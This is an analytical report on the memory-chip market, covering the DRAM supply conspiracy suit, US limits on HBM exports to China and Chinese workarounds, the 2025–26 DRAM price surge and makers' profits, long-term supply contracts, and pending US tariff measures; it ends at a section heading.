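A new suit passed this test in November 2026. Seventeen consumers and small businesses accuse Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting the supply of conventional DRAM since late 2022. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) gives the reasoning of Judge Noël Wise, who had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage.

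Wise agreed with the companies on several points. In her view, the move to HBM proved nothing by itself, since HBM was more profitable. Statements to investors did not help the plaintiffs, and neither did meetings at trade conferences without evidence of what the companies had told each other. She did not count the market's concentration for or against either side.

She gave more weight to the companies' other decisions. All three signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of conventional DRAM. Micron closed Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. All three decided in the same quarter of 2025 to abandon DDR4, the previous standard for server and PC memory. They also did not expand conventional capacity despite record prices.

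Most of these decisions have ordinary explanations when taken one at a time. A seller that expects prices to rise has good reason to avoid a long contract, and the example above shows why a large maker may not want to build at prices that would lead a small one to do so.

The customer questionnaires are harder to explain. From January 2026, all three makers allegedly asked buyers nearly identical questions about how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. Wise found that this "strongly" supported an inference of conspiracy and rejected the AI boom as an explanation because it had begun years earlier. Makers have a legitimate reason to question customers in a shortage, when many order more than they need. That explains why each maker would send a questionnaire, but not why the questions were so similar. A shared customer could have passed one maker's form to another, and the plaintiffs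 can now seek internal documents to find out whether that happened.

### What three sellers mean for trade policy

Buyers are equally exposed to a loss of output at one maker whether or not the makers have an agreement. Suppose one of ten equal makers loses a tenth of its output to an export restriction or a fire while the others are already running at full capacity. World supply falls by 1%, and in the earlier price model, with a short-run elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by about 11%. If one of three equal makers loses a tenth of its output, supply falls by 3.3% and the price rises by 40%.

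Tariffs also work differently with fewer producers. When the United States put a duty on Hynix's chips in 2003, American buyers could turn to Samsung, Micron, Infineon and others. Suppose that Samsung and SK Hynix now make 70 of every 100 chips, that American buyers want 35, and that a 25% duty applies to both Korean companies. The other makers could supply only 30 chips, even if they sold none abroad. Americans would have to buy at least five taxed chips, so the untaxed makers could charge nearly as much as the taxed ones. The Korean makers would probably absorb much of the duty only in a glut.

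## US limits on sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since 2024

In December 2024 the United States barred Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese companies without a licence, which it would normally refuse. The market has only these three sellers, which makes it easier to cut off a particular buyer. Earlier government interventions in the memory trade aimed to protect chipmakers' prices or sales, but this one was meant to limit who could build the machines that train advanced AI.

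The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, set the limits in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS reasoned that almost every accelerator for AI data centres uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and that Chinese accelerators depended on imported HBM, so cutting off the imports would slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. BIS feared those chips would help with weapons design, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The United States had restricted sales of powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still design its own processor and buy the memory for it from Korea.

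### What the rule covers

BIS needed a definition that would include HBM but not the memory in phones and PCs. It chose memory bandwidth density, the speed of a memory stack divided by the area it covers:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth in GB/s}}{\text{area in mm}^2}.$$

The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 110 square millimetres exceeds this limit above 220 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack of that size, at 1,638 gigabytes per second, has a density of about 15. Every HBM stack in production in 2024 also exceeded the limit. A DDR5 module is far below it because it delivers 51 gigabytes per second from eight or more separate chips.

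A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. A maker could have replaced one stack supplying 400 gigabytes per second with two stacks of half the area supplying 200 each, without slowing the flow of data to the processor. Both versions have the same bandwidth per unit of area, so the rule treats them alike.

By default, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses licences to sell HBM to Chinese companies and grants them for foreign companies' own sites in China. An exception allows sales without a licence if the HBM has a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, roughly the HBM2 generation of the late 2010s. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the factory that packages it with the chip. If that factory does not belong to an American or allied company, it must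 send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If a seller ships 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are unaccounted for, it has to explain the gap or report it to BIS.

HBM already mounted beside a processor is exempt from this rule and falls under the limits for the processor instead. A Chinese company therefore cannot buy a stack from Samsung to put on a Huawei processor, but it can buy the same stack on an American accelerator that is slow enough to export or has a licence. This gives Nvidia and AMD an advantage over Chinese accelerator makers in China.

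The 2024 rule also restricts equipment that a Chinese company would need to make HBM itself, including machines that etch holes for the vertical wires through each die. It covers those that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with little variation across the wafer. BIS chose speed and evenness as criteria because mass production depends on them.

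### How the rule reaches chips made in Korea

Most HBM comes from Korea, where an American export ban would ordinarily have no force. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the United States relied on an existing regulation, the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Once BIS had added HBM to its list of controlled chips, the rule applied to HBM made outside the United States too. Few makers could claim an exemption, because BIS presumes, in a related provision, that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one American tool.

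The HBM rule applied to foreign makers from the start, an approach the United States had learned from its dispute with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. According to Bown, the first American controls, in 2019, failed because Huawei bought its chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. The US government then threatened to cut those suppliers off from American equipment and software. In 1986, by contrast, the United States had needed the Japanese government to restrain Japanese companies.

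### The rules at the end of 2026

The ban on separate HBM stacks is still in force, but the rules for accelerators have changed several times. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS 2026). A chip qualifies only if its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles, is under 21,000. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the B200, does not qualify because its bandwidth is 8,000.

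According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must have the chips tested in the United States and show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. The US government takes 25% of the revenue, so it collects part of the rent on these sales, as it would under a tariff.

The other changes concern Chinese companies' computing outside China. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 BIS reminded sellers that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using restricted chips that they rent in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 570 chips at the limit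 of the January rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The November rule does not cover separate HBM stacks or change the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips. A temporary licence that lets companies send HBM through factories in China to make products for use elsewhere expires on 31 December 2026.

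### Stockpiles and the number of Chinese accelerators

Chinese companies had time to prepare for the US limits on HBM sales. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December, and buyers had expected restrictions for months. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. One of its sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

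The number of accelerators that a company can build is limited by whichever part it runs out of first. If it has $D$ processor dies and $H$ HBM stacks, and each accelerator needs $d$ dies and $h$ stacks, the most it can build is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{H}{h}\right).$$

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had secured 13 million stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of these accelerators. It also projected that CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, could produce 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000. The stockpile estimate could be far off because Huawei keeps its inventory secret, and the CXMT projection now looks too high.

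If Huawei had built 800,000 accelerators a year from a stockpile of 13 million stacks, it would have run out after about two years, at the end of 2026. Price increases in China that autumn are consistent with a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Huawei had raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). That was 20% to 50%, or roughly $6,000 to $12,000, more than it had quoted two months before. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

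*HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM, and a broker in Shenzhen was quoting about $4,000 for it. Some foreign HBM evidently still reaches China, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. Huawei's request is better evidence of a memory shortage than the price increases, because a company asks customers to bring memory only if it has processors waiting for it. So $H/h$ was smaller than $D/d$ for at least some of Huawei's output.

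HBM was also scarce and expensive outside China in 2026, so the ban did not cause all of the increase in Chinese accelerator prices. The ban's effect is the difference between what Chinese and other buyers pay for the same stack. *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, relays a Taiwanese report that the Chinese price is several times the international one. The source is weak, but buyers who depend on smugglers would be expected to pay a large premium. Brokers, smugglers and any Chinese maker able to produce HBM collect that premium.

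### CXMT's yields and Huawei's own HBM

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had yet produced HBM in volume. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes limited output by CXMT of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. CXMT sent samples to Cambricon and to Alibaba's chip designer, T-Head, in October. CXMT's yield, the share of stacks that work, was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

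At those yields, CXMT has to start 230 to 350 stacks to get as many good ones as SK Hynix gets from 100, which makes HBM a poor business for CXMT at world prices. By the earlier figures, a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of DDR5 and sells for five times the price. If the threefold figure reflects a yield like SK Hynix's, CXMT needs 7 to 10.5 times the area. A wafer of its HBM would then bring in only about half to 70% as much as a wafer of DDR5, which CXMT can sell at record prices.

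CXMT would break even if Chinese customers paid 1.4 to 2.1 times the world price for HBM. A premium of "several times" would be more than enough, so the American ban probably makes HBM worth producing for CXMT, which would otherwise earn more from ordinary memory.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use HBM of its own design. Its Ascend 950DT was to have 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a little less bandwidth than Nvidia's H200 and under a third of what eight HBM4 stacks give Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei is now shipping its own HBM, but Downing notes that it has not named the manufacturer. If a Chinese factory makes the DRAM dies, the ban is already less effective. If the dies come from foreign makers or old stocks, Huawei has only moved the stacking to China.

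Another way around the ban is to design memory that does not need HBM's production steps. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that CXMT is turning to custom 3D DRAM because it cannot buy HBM tools. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes a similar bet by Chinese accelerator designers. "3D DRAM" can mean either finished dies stacked on a processor or memory cells built vertically. The second kind requires equipment that the 2024 rule also restricts.

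### What Korean makers lost

Samsung had the most to lose from the limits, because SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia. In April 2025 Samsung attributed a fall in its quarterly HBM sales partly to US export controls on AI chips and partly to customers waiting for an improved version. Nvidia had not yet approved Samsung's HBM3E, so Samsung could not easily sell Nvidia the memory it would have sold in China.

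Korean makers' loss of HBM sales to China became less important as demand grew elsewhere. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes an HBM shortage severe enough to affect other industries, so the makers had other buyers for those stacks. SK Hynix's problem with its Dalian factory is separate because it concerns American licences for equipment.

### Does the ban pay for a rival industry?

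The main argument for the ban is that HBM is unusually hard to replace. Three companies make nearly all of it and all three depend on American tools, so the ban should leak less than one on a part with dozens of suppliers. An accelerator without HBM is idle most of the time because data reaches it too slowly. The evidence so far supports this argument. Almost two years after the ban began, no company in China was producing HBM in volume, and the country's leading accelerator maker was asking customers to supply their own memory. Because HBM was in short supply, the ban also cost little to the companies that had to obey it.

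Critics can answer that the ban gives Chinese memory makers customers they could not otherwise have won. Cambricon and T-Head would have little reason to test stacks from a line with a 20% to 30% yield if they could order from SK Hynix. Each order also gives CXMT experience, which lowers its costs. Higher prices after the 1986 agreement similarly helped Samsung and other Korean makers, which stayed in the market after the price floors ended.

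The comparison with Korea is imperfect. Korean companies could buy American equipment and license American technology in the 1980s, while the 2024 rule restricts both HBM and the tools for making it. The ban gives CXMT a financial incentive to enter the HBM market but also makes entry slower and more expensive. CXMT's record year is also poor evidence that the ban is financing a rival, because the company mostly sells ordinary DRAM, and the worldwide shortage has raised DRAM prices. China's government had also been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before the ban.

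Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of their home market from Nvidia and AMD. If they are right, Chinese accelerator makers will have a large and secure source of income and will want a Chinese supplier of HBM. But the US limits on accelerators would push the market toward Chinese accelerators even without an HBM ban.

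The ban has therefore delayed China's progress but will leave a stronger competitor later. How well that trade-off serves the US depends mainly on CXMT's yield. If CXMT stays near 30% for several more years, Chinese accelerator makers will remain short of memory while AI advances very quickly. If it reaches 60% in a year or two, which is possible on a new production line, the ban will have delayed those accelerator makers only briefly and left the three existing memory makers with a fourth competitor.

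### How Chinese AI developers coped

Chinese developers learned to train with less computing power before the HBM ban could affect them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024, the month the rule took effect, and reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China with slower links between chips to meet an earlier US rule, but had not reduced its memory. DeepSeek's savings were therefore a response to limits on processors and links, and perhaps to its budget, but not to a shortage of HBM.

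Some of the same methods do save memory bandwidth. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word-piece passes through only a small part of the network. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, gives the example of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 that has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, an accelerator with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second could read the 40 billion active parameters 100 times a second, but all 744 billion only about five times. The machine still has to store all 744 billion, which takes at least six 144-gigabyte cards. A mixture-of-experts design therefore helps a developer with slow HBM more than one with too little HBM.

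Chinese developers can avoid the ban on separate HBM stacks by renting computers abroad. A developer that trains its model in a Malaysian data centre, for example, uses accelerators whose HBM was never exported to China. BIS restricted this practice in November 2026. It is too early to know how much computing Chinese developers will lose, because their suppliers may obtain licences and small clusters remain below the threshold. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 would exceed the threshold nearly threefold.

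Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also reduces the need for computing. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can then skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of memory bandwidth. At $10 per million word-pieces, 10 million answers of 2,000 word-pieces each would cost $200,000, about the price of five Ascend 950DT cards.

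OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Export controls on memory do not prevent distillation, because a developer needs only access to the stronger model. The company that runs that model has to detect and block such use. Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, estimates that a frontier training run now costs about 40 times as much as matching the previous frontier through reinforcement learning and distillation on an open model. He expects the cost of matching the previous frontier to fall towards $5 million.

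Distillation works best for abilities that another model already has, so it helps a developer catch up more than lead. The developer still needs a capable base model and enough accelerators to serve its users, and serving is the work that depends most on HBM.

Matsuoka judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched or beat leading closed models on some tests of long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the price. Chinese developers might have done better still with more memory, so this result does not show that the HBM ban failed. Any remaining gap does not show that the ban worked either, because Chinese developers have also faced limits on accelerators since 2022 and on the tools for making advanced processors, and American companies have spent more on computing. Huawei's unfilled processors are evidence that memory was its scarcest part in late 2026, but no comparable evidence separates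 the ban's effect on Chinese AI models from the effects of the other limits.

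## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Between the autumn of 2025 and the end of 2026, DRAM prices rose more steeply than after the 1986 agreement or in the boom of 2016–18. This time no trade agreement preceded the rise, and no government had set a minimum price or an export quota. The American ban on selling HBM to China was in force, but it left more HBM for other buyers. The tariffs the United States threatened in 2026 would therefore have added to prices that demand and the chipmakers' own decisions had already raised.

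### Contract prices, quarter by quarter

In October 2025, SK hynix (2025) announced that it had settled its HBM supply for 2026 and found buyers for all the conventional (non-HBM) DRAM and flash storage it would make that year. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce reported in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

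TrendForce's forecasts then fell behind the market. In early January 2026 it expected prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter (DRAMeXchange, *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*, 2026). Four weeks later TrendForce (2026) raised this to 90–95%. Matsuoka puts the actual rise at about 90%, and *The Kernel's Write* (Shim, Mohr and Levis, 2026) reports that mainstream memory modules roughly doubled in price. The forecast for the second quarter was a rise of 58–63% (EMSNow, *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*). In July, suppliers were signalling a third-quarter rise of about 30%, according to *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026). The later figures for both quarters come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of TrendForce's October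 estimates.

| Quarter | Early forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% | about 90% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 30% | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | 10–20%, still an estimate |

A chip that cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025 would cost about $66 by the end of 2026, using a 90% rise in the first quarter of 2026 and the lower figure for each quarter after that. With the higher figures, it would cost about $85. This calculation is rough because it multiplies estimates from different dates, and some large buyers have contracts that limit how fast their price can rise. But the makers' sales are consistent with it. Samsung's memory sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 5.3 times those of a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리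 매출만 140.7조*. The calculation gives a sixfold to sevenfold price rise for conventional DRAM over the same period, while Samsung's figure also includes flash and HBM.

HBM prices rose later than conventional DRAM prices because makers had already settled most of the 2026 HBM supply. By the end of September 2026, Micron had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. At those prices, a 48-gigabyte (384-gigabit) stack would cost about $1,150 to $2,110.

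In December 2025 Micron estimated the world market for HBM at about $35 billion that year and forecast about $100 billion for 2028. Most of the price increases came after that forecast, so the market could reach $100 billion sooner.

### What the makers earned

| Company | Period in 2026 | Sales | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | July–September | ₩147.1 trillion | ₩106.5 trillion | 72% |
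| SK Hynix | July–September | ₩104.6 trillion | ₩83.3 trillion | 80% |
| Micron | June–August | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 81% |

The Samsung figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and the SK Hynix figures come from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit was four times its operating profit for all of 2018, the peak of the previous boom.

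Nearly all of this profit came from higher prices. In the quarter that ended in May 2026, Micron (2026) reported sales of $41.5 billion, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, while the cost of the goods it sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 38% to 85%.

By the summer of 2026, Micron was earning higher margins on memory for phones and PCs than on memory for AI. In the spring of 2025 its phone and PC unit had a gross margin of 24%, against 58% for its cloud unit. By the summer of 2026 the phone and PC unit was at 90% and the cloud unit at 83%, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). Micron expects higher HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability with ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. That is hard to reconcile with the August estimate that HBM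 cost five times as much per bit, unless the estimate referred to new contracts and Micron was still delivering under old ones.

Micron's client unit, which sells memory for phones and PCs, had the company's highest margin but was the only unit to ship less memory that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron may have already promised the wafers to data-centre customers, who sign for years at a time. Alternatively, the margin may have been high because Micron and its rivals were supplying so little. The consumers suing the three makers argue something close to the second explanation, but Micron's accounts are consistent with both.

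### From AI spending to scarce phones

The shortage began with spending on data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash would take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

The second share looks too high. If the companies spent $100 billion in 2025, they would spend $198 billion in 2026 and $297 billion in 2027. Their spending on everything except memory would then fall from $105 billion in 2026 to $95 billion in 2027. But SK Hynix expects the electric power these companies have secured to more than double in 2027, and they are unlikely to buy fewer buildings and processors when they have more power to use.

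Besides accelerators, AI companies need ordinary servers, where AI agents run programs and search files. As processors for these servers became easier to get in late 2026, cloud companies ordered more memory modules for them. This comes from TrendForce's fourth-quarter outlook, which *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) sets out product by product.

Memory makers responded by giving their most advanced production lines to HBM and server memory. They also raised the prices of products whose prices had lagged, which EMSNow calls "catch-up pricing". The server memory shortage spread to these products because they compete for the same wafers.

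Production of older memory fell most. The makers have been cutting back GDDR6, a memory for graphics cards, and older consumer DRAM, which leaves buyers dependent on smaller Taiwanese producers. Large flash drives for data centres also contain DRAM, and Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, reported in July that a shortage of those drives was making DDR4 more expensive. AI demand therefore raised the price of older chips while the makers were giving up production of them.

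Phone and PC makers got less memory and paid more for it. Smartphone production kept falling in late 2026 as companies used up the chips they had bought cheaply, but phone memory stayed scarce because memory makers were also reducing its supply. PC makers kept buying memory because they feared that 2027 would be worse, even though expensive parts were already hurting laptop sales. Samsung, which both sells and buys memory, earned 106.5 trillion won in its chip division and lost 600 billion won in its phone and network business.

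New factories will add little before 2027–28. SK Hynix planned to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026, but mainly to make HBM4, and its first plant at a new site in Yongin starts production in 2027. Micron spent $19.6 billion on plant and equipment in the nine months to May 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Spending on that scale is evidence that the makers are not simply refusing to expand, though the evidence is weaker for conventional DRAM because much of the new capacity is for HBM.

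### Long-term agreements and prepayments

American cloud companies reserved capacity early and accepted higher prices, and other buyers had to pay similar prices or lose their allocation. During 2026, memory makers turned these reservations into multi-year contracts.

Micron had signed 16 such agreements by June. According to Fortune, four were with the largest cloud companies and nine with smaller car-industry suppliers, which leaves three for medium-sized technology companies. The contracts run from 2026 to 2030 and are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay whether or not they take the chips. SK Hynix's agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nam describes all 14 customers as global cloud providers, but Hsiao (2026) calls them only "major customers" in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*.

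SK Hynix's contracts typically last five years and include deposits and a price band, according to an account of its October earnings call by 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Suppose the band is $8 to $14 a chip and a customer buys a million chips. If the market price rises to $20, the customer pays $14 a chip and saves $6 million. If it falls to $5, the customer pays $8 a chip, or $3 million more than the market price in total. Price bands kept some sellers' server-memory prices from rising as fast as the market average in late 2026.

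Advance payments grew quickly in the summer of 2026. At the end of May, Micron held about $570 million in customer payments for chips that were more than a year from delivery. Three months later it held $12.9 billion. In the 1988 shortage, by contrast, most large buyers had only informal commitments, and some suppliers cut the promised quantities.

SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" until 2029. This claim includes volumes still under negotiation, so it overstates what customers have committed to buy. The company also said HBM customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some of those requests are probably exaggerated, as orders often are in a shortage.

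The design of the stacks is better evidence of a real HBM shortage. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, have switched from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to get more accelerators out of the same number of dies. With 1,200 dies, a maker can build 100 12-layer stacks or 150 8-layer stacks. At the 98% bonding rate used earlier, about 78 of the 12-layer stacks work, compared with about 128 of the 8-layer stacks. The customer gets over 60% more working stacks, but each has a third less memory unless the dies hold more.

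### Buyers without a contract

In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers outside the long-term agreements. If a maker's output stays at 100 units and the amount going to contract customers rises from 50 to 65, the remainder falls from 50 to 35, a drop of 30%. The forecast cannot refer to total output, because under the price model used earlier, losing 30% of the world's DRAM would multiply its price by about 35, and price increases were slowing at the time.

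Server and PC makers are partly protected. For 2026, the memory makers agreed on quantities with PC makers and memory module assemblers, and delivered them each quarter at the prevailing price. PC makers could get less in 2027 as more capacity goes to servers. EconoTimes, citing a Korean newspaper, reported that even Apple, one of the largest buyers of phone memory, was close to a multi-year contract with Samsung starting in 2027.

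Smaller cloud companies and universities mostly buy finished servers. They have no contract with a memory maker, so they depend on the server company's allocation and pay whatever memory costs when they order. They can't lock in a price by paying a deposit years ahead, and a university with a fixed grant can't easily raise its budget between requesting a quote and placing the order. National laboratories are in a stronger position. Matsuoka notes that governments buy their supercomputers at negotiated prices from budgets that do not depend on revenue from selling computing.

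### Stargate and the 40 percent figure

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Samsung and SK Hynix on 1 October 2025, it said that the two companies were targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, or 40% of the industry's capacity at the time of about 2.25 million. Many accounts of the shortage overstate this target, saying that Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build AI data centres with partners, will take up to 40% of the world's DRAM.

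The calculation divides a future target by present capacity. If industry capacity grows to 3 million wafers a month by the time the makers reach the target, the share will be 30%. The target is also only a plan, because Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent, which don't oblige OpenAI to buy a given quantity or the makers to deliver it. Micron's take-or-pay contracts are much firmer.

OpenAI must have received far less than 40% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026, because all AI buyers together, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were projected to use only about 20%. Matsuoka attributes the 40% figure to press reports but also calls Stargate the largest concentration of memory bought near peak prices, which letters of intent are not enough to establish.

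The announcement may still have raised prices. Other buyers learned that one customer might want more than a third of the industry's current capacity, and contract prices rose 45–50% in the same quarter. But SK Hynix reported at the end of that month that it had sold its 2026 output, so buyers were already competing for chips, and the announcement's effect on prices is hard to isolate.

### When the shortage might end

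| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, a research firm | November 2026 | Prices settle around the middle of 2027 |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | Prices keep rising in 2027, by 0–5% a quarter in the second half |
| Matsuoka | July 2026 | Prices return to normal from 2028, or stay high until 2030 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Demand exceeds supply by more in 2027 than in 2026 |
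| Micron | Autumn 2026 | Supply becomes even tighter in 2027 and 2028 |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | The shortage lasts through 2030 |

Micron's forecast comes from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce, and TrendForce's figures imply that DRAM will cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. The three makers expect the longest shortages, but they are also asking customers to sign five-year contracts, which a customer who expected a glut in 2028 would not sign. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, though the independent forecasts were too low in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

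SK Hynix expects DRAM deliveries to customers to grow by about 25% in 2027. In the price model, with an elasticity of 0.1 and prices at 6.6 to 8.5 times their old level, buyers would want only 21–24% more DRAM than the industry makes at the old price. The extra 25% would therefore end the shortage within a year if demand stood still. For the shortage to last until 2030, demand must keep growing about as fast as supply every year. SK Hynix expects this, since it forecasts that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow 40% a year until 2030.

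### The case for a glut

Matsuoka gives a crash a probability of 25%, as high as any of his other four scenarios. He estimates that developers are cutting the memory traffic needed to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) by 30% a year. At that rate, customers' token purchases would have to roughly double every year for four years for the data centres already announced to pay for themselves. If efficiency improves by only 15% a year, purchases would have to grow about 1.6-fold each year. He thinks that published token counts overstate paying demand, and that companies began trying to use fewer tokens in the second quarter of 2026. He had only a few months of data on that change, and he treats a peak in demand around 2028 as only one serious possibility.

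Memory makers answer that their industry has changed. SK Hynix argues that more investment and more factories do not automatically produce more memory, because HBM uses more wafer area and each new generation of DRAM is harder to make. Shim and colleagues agree that the cost of making a bit of DRAM has barely fallen for a decade. They think expanding capacity may end the AI price spike, but not this plateau. Together these arguments make a return to the old rate of price decline unlikely, but prices could still fall from the level that gives Micron an 87% gross margin.

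Suppose AI spending falls when HBM is using 30 of every 100 wafers, and HBM customers cancel a third of their orders. Switching those ten wafers back to ordinary DRAM raises its supply from 70 units to 80, or 14%. In the price model, this cuts the price by almost three-quarters, so a $100 chip that cost Micron $13 to make would sell for $26. Every maker would still earn money on each chip and so would keep producing. New Chinese factories would add to the surplus, since most of China's planned capacity should open within two years, according to EconoTimes.

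Long-term contracts would protect the makers from part of such a fall, but only if the customers could still pay. The most exposed customers are AI companies that have promised to buy far more than their current income covers. Micron's $12.9 billion in advance payments is less than a quarter of its sales in the summer of 2026 alone.

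## US tariff pressure on Korean memory makers in 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had been threatening tariffs on imported memory chips for almost a year but had not imposed them. Samsung and SK Hynix could ship memory chips to American customers without paying any of the new chip tariffs. Those tariffs applied to HBM only if it arrived mounted on certain accelerators, and even then most American buyers were exempt. The threats still mattered because they were meant to influence where the two companies build their next factories.

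| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff on certain AI chips (Section 232) | In force since 15 January | Covers only HBM mounted on two narrow classes of accelerator |
| Broad chip tariff (Section 232) | Threatened, with no published rate, date or product list | Would probably cover DRAM, HBM and flash |
| Forced-labour duty (Section 301) | In force since 24 July | None, because it leaves out chips |
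| Excess-capacity duty (Section 301) | Proposed on 25 November | None in the draft, which also leaves out chips |
| Netlist's patent case | Investigation open as of July | Could block imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM |

### What the January tariff covers

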